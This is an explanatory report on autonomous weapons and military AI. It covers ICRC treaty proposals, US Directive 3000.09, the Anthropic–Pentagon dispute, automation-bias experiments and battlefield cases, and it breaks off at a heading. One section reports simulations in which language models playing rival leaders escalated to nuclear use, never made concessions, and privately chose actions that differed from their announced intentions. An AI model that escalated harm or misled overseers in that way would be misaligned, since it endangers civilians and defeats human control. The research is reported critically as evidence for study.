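The attack near the town is a case that general rules don't settle. One army's lawyers might accept a two-hour search, while another's might refuse anything longer than ten minutes. Both could cite the duty to take feasible precautions, and no authority would be likely to decide between them before launch. The ICRC fears that what armies do in practice will then determine what the rules mean. If enough armies adopt loose interpretations, civilians may gradually lose the protection they now have.

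A treaty would not necessarily be clearer than existing law. The ICRC's proposed test for unpredictable weapons depends on whether people can "sufficiently" understand and predict their effects, and governments could disagree about that word for as long as they have disagreed about "feasible". The proposed prohibition on targeting people would be much easier to apply, as would a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The case for new law is therefore strongest for the ICRC's most specific proposals, which would probably also require armed forces to give up the most.

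### US Directive 3000.09

A government that rejects new international rules can still set its own. In November 2012, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. It reissued the directive on January 25, 2023.

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that a weapon's design must allow its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. That flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since a missile defence system needs different supervision from a weapon that searches for vehicles to attack. However, the directive does not require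 a person to approve each strike, so a commander could exercise the appropriate judgement once, at launch, and leave the weapon to operate without further approval.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive also includes procedures to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate within a defined area, allow people to terminate their use and withstand enemy manipulation. These safeguards overlap considerably with the ICRC's proposed restrictions. But the directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. It also does not cover mines or any system that is not itself a weapon, which seems to leave out much decision-support software.

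Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard clinic, which worked on the same review, thought the directive might even make autonomous weapons easier to develop. This is plausible, since engineers can learn from an approval procedure what they must do to get approval.

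Certain highly autonomous and potentially lethal weapons need a review by senior officials, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The need is likely to seem most urgent during a war, when mistakes would also do the most harm. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 has since required notification to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress might therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon was in use.

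On June 5, 2026 the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline, so the provisions described here are from the 2023 version. The order sought both to make AI systems reliable and controllable and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", aims that may conflict. It defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but that action may come only after a weapon has mistakenly hit an ambulance, for example. The ICRC also asks that commanders be able to foresee a weapon's effects before launching it.

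Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an allied country could withdraw permission for US bases or overflights after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. This practical argument might persuade people who are unconvinced by the ICRC.

Definitions also complicate the revision. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the existing terms. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating the whole kill chain (the linked steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. This change could bring targeting software under the directive, addressing a problem that the ICRC's proposed treaty does not.

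The directive requires AI weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that, according to government auditors, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These gaps in implementation weaken the claim that national procedures make international rules unnecessary, though they do not show that any particular weapon was unsafe.

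Some senators want to put parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If it became law, a future administration could not drop the requirement by rewriting a directive. But the bill does not specify what that judgment should consist of, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, so the requirement would still be vague.

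Other countries' policies do not provide a common standard either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three different formulations of the human role in AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners alone. National rules can adapt much faster than a treaty, as the order for annual reviews shows. But a government can loosen its policy as quickly as it tightened it, so its rivals have little reason to rely on that policy when they decide what to build.

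### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive did. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for various military purposes since 2024. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

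The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It still refused to accept the exceptions, and on March 3 Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic presented a supply-chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

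Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco made the administration remove one label, while an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other, PBS reported. In late August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The litigation concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier and did not determine whether fully autonomous weapons comply with IHL.

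The phrase "all lawful purposes" is only as strict a safeguard as the law behind it. The 2023 directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, so using one that had passed its reviews would presumably count as a lawful purpose. Anthropic's exception would have ruled out that use for Claude. The disagreement mattered because the existing rules left the question open, as the ICRC says they do.

The government also had a serious argument that the decision belonged to it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on the administration's behalf that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". An army cannot easily rely on software whose maker might withdraw it during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a government. The ICRC agrees that states should set the limits, though it wants them to do so together. A company's refusal is also a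 weak form of arms control, because a competitor can accept the contract.

The June memorandum reduced the scope for such refusals. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described it as urging closer work with AI companies as long as they complied with the Pentagon's demands. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The limits on US forces' autonomous weapons therefore come largely from IHL and from the directive that the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

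## What controlled tests show about the machines and the people supervising them

The ICRC argues for human control partly on the grounds that commanders often cannot foresee what a weapon will do and that human judgement protects civilians. Researchers have tested versions of both claims. Some have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, and others have given cadets, officers and members of the public wrong advice from a machine to see who would follow it. These experiments used simulations, not real weapons, so they are better evidence of how control can fail than of how often it fails in war.

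### Why a learned recogniser fails in new conditions

A recogniser is software that sorts images or other sensor readings into categories, such as military and civilian vehicles. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, adjusting it automatically until its output matches most of the labels. It will rely on whatever separates the categories in the training data, including coincidences, and not necessarily on the features a soldier would look for.

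In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, deliberately trained a flawed program to tell wolves from huskies. In the training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The program then labelled a husky on snow as a wolf, because it had learned to detect snow.

A military recogniser could develop the same kind of fault without anyone intending it. If most training images of armoured vehicles came from exercises in dry, open country, the software might rely partly on the background to identify them. It would then score well on other images from the same exercises and poorly in a town in winter. Engineers call this problem distribution shift: the conditions of use differ from those in the training data. It is common in war because smoke, mud and damage change how vehicles look, armies bring in new models, and civilians flee in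 trucks that soldiers have left behind.

Broader training data reduces the problem. But developers have to guess which conditions to include, and some of the situations that matter most legally, such as a crew surrendering or a troop carrier converted into an ambulance, are rare in any collection of images.

The remaining errors are hard to foresee. People mostly make mistakes in conditions that other people also find difficult, such as fog or dusk, so a commander can allow for them. A recogniser may fail on an image that looks clear to a person and still give its wrong answer a high confidence score. Every copy of the same software will also make the same mistake, whereas tired sentries will make different ones.

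Testing gives only partial protection. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. These results hold only in conditions similar to those of the tests. The ICRC's doubts about whether users can foresee a weapon's effects are therefore well founded for target-recognition systems that armies use in varied surroundings, but weaker for missile defences at sea.

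### Twenty military vehicles in a thousand

A recogniser can propose many wrong targets even when it performs exactly as well as it did in tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that software monitors a road used by 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, and flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. It would flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. The same arithmetic applies to any recogniser.

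The software flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It also flags 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 20. So it proposes about 39 targets, roughly half of them civilian.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this software classifies 98% of vehicles correctly. Software that never flagged anything would also score 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian. How many of the proposed targets are lawful depends heavily on the mix of traffic, so a single accuracy figure gives very little information about it.

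| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19% |

An army might test the software against an armoured column, get excellent results, and then use it on a road full of commuters. About half its proposals there would be wrong, although the software had not changed.

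If the software controlled an autonomous weapon, nobody would check the 20 wrong flags before the strikes. With a decision-support system, the number of wrong targets that get through depends on the reviewer. One who rejects 60% of them leaves about 8, while one who rejects 20% leaves about 16. Even with the better reviewer, almost a third of the approved vehicles would be civilian, assuming all 19 correct targets are also approved. A reviewer would have to reject 95% of the wrong targets to leave only one.

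That may be difficult even for a careful person. Some of the civilian vehicles that fool the software will also look military to a human, especially if the reviewer sees only the same blurred image. Another source of information, such as a report from someone near the road, would probably help more than looking at the picture again.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems that are each predictable can produce surprising results when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone corrected it. Either of these simple rules would probably have been harmless against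 a human competitor.

Opposing weapons could interact in a similar way, and the people responsible would know less about what was happening. An army can test its own system thoroughly, but it cannot test how that system will interact with the enemy's, which is secret and may change during the war. If the systems react within seconds, an exchange between them may be over before a supervisor understands how it began.

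The American political scientist Horowitz (2026) argues that, for nuclear weapons, this danger depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. He thinks governments are less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk "escalation at machine speed" when they are more confident that they could retaliate. A government that fears losing its arsenal in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its response. His argument is theoretical, and armies would be unlikely to publish experiments on opposing weapons. In the closest public tests, language models play rival governments.

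### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, learn to generate text by training on a very large amount of it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early experiment from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues tested five widely available models. In each simulation, one model ran eight agents, each governing a different country, through a 14-day crisis that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would do so.

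*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. Rare escalation is hard to test for because a short trial will probably miss it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions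 ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated an already severe choice. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when they were losing.

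The results for GPT-5.2 are probably the most relevant to human control. In games without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game. It did so every time when there was a deadline, and won 75% of those games. In two of the deadline games, Gemini's written reasoning cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats, just before GPT-5.2 ended the game with a nuclear attack. An officer who had tried out GPT-5.2 only in exercises without a deadline could easily have made the same mistake of expecting restraint. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

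The experiment is weaker evidence that AI advisers would lead real governments into nuclear war. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win. Payne also gave one of the rival powers a risk-tolerant leader, and no people played the same game for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that they changed their answers when the scenario changed slightly.

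*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a continuing game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

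On the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. This is much less alarming than Payne's result. Each scenario was a single question, with no opponent to beat and no earlier moves to respond to, and the researchers always offered the option of not escalating. A different version of Gemini from the one Payne used chose not to escalate 58% of the time, more than any other model. It also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though only in 1.9% of its answers.

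The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. This was partly due to the test's design, which used a setting that adds randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. An army could reduce the randomness. But the order of the options should not affect a sound recommendation, and a planner who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often when the prompt included added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike.

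These tests are stronger evidence that language models are hard to predict than that they are warlike. How aggressive a model seems depends on the version, the wording and whether it is playing a game. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently, so armies would have to test each one.

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by shaping the options a leader sees. The 2026 paper on arms control argues that no agreement could realistically be enforced if armies relied on such models, because nobody can verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic choice. This seems too strong, because states could agree to keep models out of certain decisions without predicting what the models would do,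 although checking compliance would still be difficult.

### What people do when the machine is wrong

The supervisor has to notice if the machine's advice is unreliable. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system (*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). The bias can make someone act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

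*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

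Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make soldiers worse at supervising AI.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants saw eight images in turn, each for less than a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants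 that the decision was theirs, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials in the first experiment and 65% in the second. In the trials where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second, below the 50% expected from guessing.

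Much of this deference was understandable. The symbol had disappeared, so participants could not check their answers, and the researchers never told them whether they or the robot had been right. On average, people in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and thinks an adviser is more capable has a good reason to switch. The participants' mistake was to think the robot capable without evidence, and reviewers could make the same mistake with targeting software if nobody tells them how often it is wrong.

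Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to make people uncertain about a decision they would treat as grave, and stress that it did not resemble real military target identification. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

### Tests on cadets and officers

More recent experiments with military participants have mostly found less deference. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

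In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. In the vehicle example, these rates would leave about two wrong targets after review by the cadets and four after review by the civilians, compared with between 11 and 13 at Holbrook's rates. The comparison is very rough because people in all these experiments gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, while the reviewer of a target list often sees the machine's answer first.

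The cadets also responded to relevant information, roughly as good supervisors should. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made little difference.

The experiment cannot show that military training produced the result, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%. They also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians did. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences.

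Kahn and colleagues also counted algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which probably exaggerates people's distrust. The researchers acknowledge that someone who keeps a first answer may simply be confident in it, and the number of trials suggests they also counted people whose first answer already matched the advice.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating an AI recogniser's detections, and some of the labels were wrong. What the stranger was carrying often affected whether trainees made the right decision, but the labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant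 difference.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees preferred to trust their own eyes, partly because the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the test could have missed a modest effect. But if soldiers do ignore such labels, they avoid being misled by wrong ones but also get no help from correct ones, so an army could not count on the software to prevent mistakes.

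The largest of these military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

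In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that appears to be the same one. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias but warned that this was one study with clear limitations.

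This result seriously challenges the assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, as Shereshevsky describes it, the experiment compared how willing people were to approve strikes proposed by software and by colleagues, and did not measure how many wrong targets they caught. Officers could approve fewer strikes from software than from colleagues and still let most of the software's mistakes through.

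Distrusting the machine is not necessarily safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In such a case more trust in the machine would have saved lives, so human judgement is not automatically a safeguard.

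Two other studies looked at what military people say about AI. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people rarely describe themselves as blindly following anything, so their actual choices would be better evidence. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more for non-lethal purposes, when it was precise, and when humans kept some control. International oversight also increased their trust, which suggests that the kind of rules the ICRC wants might make officers more willing to use military AI.

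### Machines that are usually right

Research on doctors gives a reason for caution about the Israeli and Australian results, which seem to favour the supervisors, because it looked at what happens after people have come to trust a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

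When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both groups were doing their normal kind of work with the image in front of them, so neither expertise nor the chance to check fully protected them. The suggestions were wrong unrealistically often for a medical product, but that should have made the mistakes easier to notice.

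An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found more generally that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So improving a targeting system may reduce its mistakes but also make its users less likely to catch those that remain. Total harm could still fall, and almost certainly would with a large enough improvement, but by less than the drop in the software's error rate suggests.

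The first ten mammograms may explain much of the difference between the radiologists and the trainee officers. Dobos and colleagues warned their participants about errors and gave them 12 short films, with no period in which the labels proved reliable. An officer who has used a system daily for three months and seen it get most things right may behave more like the radiologists.

### What the experiments leave out

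Most of these participants were volunteers, and they may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. Of the 529 West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues invited, fewer than half completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit. Participants' mistakes also killed no one. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but fear, anger and pressure from a commander could also push them to approve quickly.

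Most of the tests also leave out fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, is an exception. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve detection when people were alert. When they were tired, their performance with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. Tired reviewers may therefore be especially confident about some of the targets that most need a second opinion.

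Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the machine had missed. They also warn that an army's procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. If a commander tells staff to accept any recommendation above a certain confidence score, wrong strikes will follow even if nobody has automation bias, and tests on individuals cannot detect that kind of failure.

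The largest gap in the evidence concerns the software. Armies do not publish the error rates of the systems they use, so outsiders cannot test how a real target-recognition system's mistakes interact with a real reviewer's habits. The replica of the Israeli system came closest, but it reproduced what users see and reveals little about how often the original proposes a wrong target. Investigations of recent wars provide some evidence about those errors, but no controlled comparisons.

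### Training, warnings and explanations

Several results suggest that armies could improve supervision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend combining training, better design and better procedures. The West Point results fit this advice but do not prove it. The academy teaches its cadets about the limits of AI, and the cadets were the group that paid attention to how thoroughly a system had been tested.

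Warning people that an AI system may be wrong has had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 study in which people classified tissue samples with advice from a biased system, supports such warnings. The Australian trainees also received a warning and were not misled. But Holbrook's robot told people it could make mistakes, and most followed it anyway. A warning probably helps most when people have another way to find the answer, so it does little for a reviewer who has only the software's image.

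In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and improved people's evaluations, but Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that ones that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful explanation would give a reviewer something to check, such as which intelligence reports a recommendation relied on and how old they were.

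Another option is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such techniques reduced excessive trust. But most of their own participants gave way to the machine even after committing to an answer. The technique may work only when people have enough information to form a confident opinion of their own.

### Speed and the number of targets

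All these remedies take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armies buy the software. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The smaller unit has far fewer people to notice a mistake, unless the army assigns some of the staff it no longer needs for targeting to checking.

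Shereshevsky considers scale a more profound risk than automation bias. In his example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. He and Yuval Shany argue that software could remove this limit and allow far more destruction, even if every target were lawful and every reviewer careful. They suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such software, or allowing those strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument rests on theory and that it is unclear whether armies in the most bitter conflicts would destroy much less without the software.

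*Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that a human override at the last moment is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because that is when time is shortest and information poorest. The experiments do not justify quite so strong a claim, since the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice within a few seconds. But the results do suggest that armies should not rely on the final check alone.

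Decisions made earlier can prevent more errors. In the vehicle example, a commander who used the software only when 98 civilian vehicles were on the road, instead of 980, would face about two wrong flags instead of 20, with the same software and reviewer. The ICRC's proposed limits on where and when armies may use autonomous weapons would reduce errors in the same way, without relying on anyone to spot a mistake in seconds.

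## What has been reported from recent wars

Simulations cannot show whether weapons are moving towards less human control, because that depends on what armies do. Reports from recent wars vary greatly in quality, and many come from parties with a stake in the answer, such as an army defending its conduct, a manufacturer with drones to sell or a government examining its enemy's weapons.

Journalists also tend to conflate remotely piloted drones, decision-support software and autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) treats drones as the main example of autonomous weapons, although pilots control most of them. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) writes that Russian drones in Ukraine are "deciding which humans to kill", but he links to an investigation of a drone that its developers had apparently trained to recognise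 propane tanks. Asking who chose the specific target makes the cases easier to compare.

| Case | Kind of system | Who chose the specific target |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks in Sudan | Drones, with no documented autonomy | Presumably a pilot or planner |
| Final-stage guidance in Ukraine | Piloted drone that homes in by itself | A pilot |
| Libya, 2020 | Loitering munition, reportedly with an autonomous mode | Disputed |
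| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Autonomous weapon | The drones, according to their maker |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Autonomous weapon | The drone, at a petrol station that people had picked, according to Ukrainian investigators |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Decision-support software | Officers, from software recommendations |
| Iran, 2026 | Decision-support software | Officers, with help from software |

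### Drone attacks in Sudan

Drones have killed many civilians in Sudan, but no one has documented that these drones acted autonomously. In November 2026, the UN reported that drone attacks over one weekend had killed at least 19 people, including ten children, in West Darfur, South Darfur and North Kordofan. A Sudanese official said one attack killed more than 150 people, according to a New York Times report that Deen cites.

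Deen does not identify the drones or mention any autonomous function. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Sudan among the conflicts where fighters have used "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons", but gives no model, date or place. Both the Sudanese army and its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, fly large remotely piloted drones and launch one-way attack drones, which generally fly to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. A person chooses the target for both types of drone, including when the target is a market or a clinic.

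Few independent investigators can reach the wreckage in Sudan, so autonomous attacks could have gone unnoticed. The evidence so far from the war supports the ICRC's concern about weapons spreading beyond governments' control, but little of it bears on whether machines are taking over decisions from people.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

The clearest shift from human to machine control has happened in Ukraine, in the last seconds of a drone's flight. Jamming is often strongest near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal of a low-flying drone. A pilot who loses the video feed at that point usually misses. Engineers have therefore added a small computer to some drones. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows its image from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it without a radio link.

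Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently this final stage was the only part of an attack in which either side used machine vision on a large scale. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed cluster of defence technology companies, have since run a large test of such guidance against moving ground targets. The ministry wanted to find the best products and buy them quickly, and said the technology already worked on the battlefield, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026).

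These drones are not autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, because a person has already selected the target. But if the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a soldier raises his hands at the last moment. For now this loss is small, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a gunner cannot recall a shell either. If better cameras let the software lock on from five kilometres away, the same drone would fly for three minutes with nobody able to call it off.

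Armies can get around jamming without giving machines more control. Both sides also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot stays in control until impact, though the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Armies that choose autonomy over fibre are therefore weighing range, cost and numbers.

A drone that can follow a marked vehicle already has the camera and computer it would need to look for vehicles itself. The remaining step is largely software, as Spoljaric warned in 2023. Someone has probably taken that step at least once, but many headlines overstate the evidence.

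### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles date the first autonomous attack on people to March 2020. Forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government were then attacking troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from the Tripoli area. A year later, a UN Panel of Experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating units and their convoys.

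The Kargu-2 is a small armed quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or say which attacks had used the autonomous mode.

The panel's task was to monitor an arms embargo, so it needed to establish which weapons had reached Libya and who had supplied them. Investigators can establish both from wreckage. The panel published no evidence about whether an operator had confirmed a particular strike, a question irrelevant to the embargo.

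STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying the story. His answer was also ambiguous, because pressing a button could mean approving a strike or launching a weapon that needs no further approval. The report that a weapon capable of attacking autonomously was in the battle is credible, but there is no proof that it attacked anyone autonomously.

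### The test near Bakhmut

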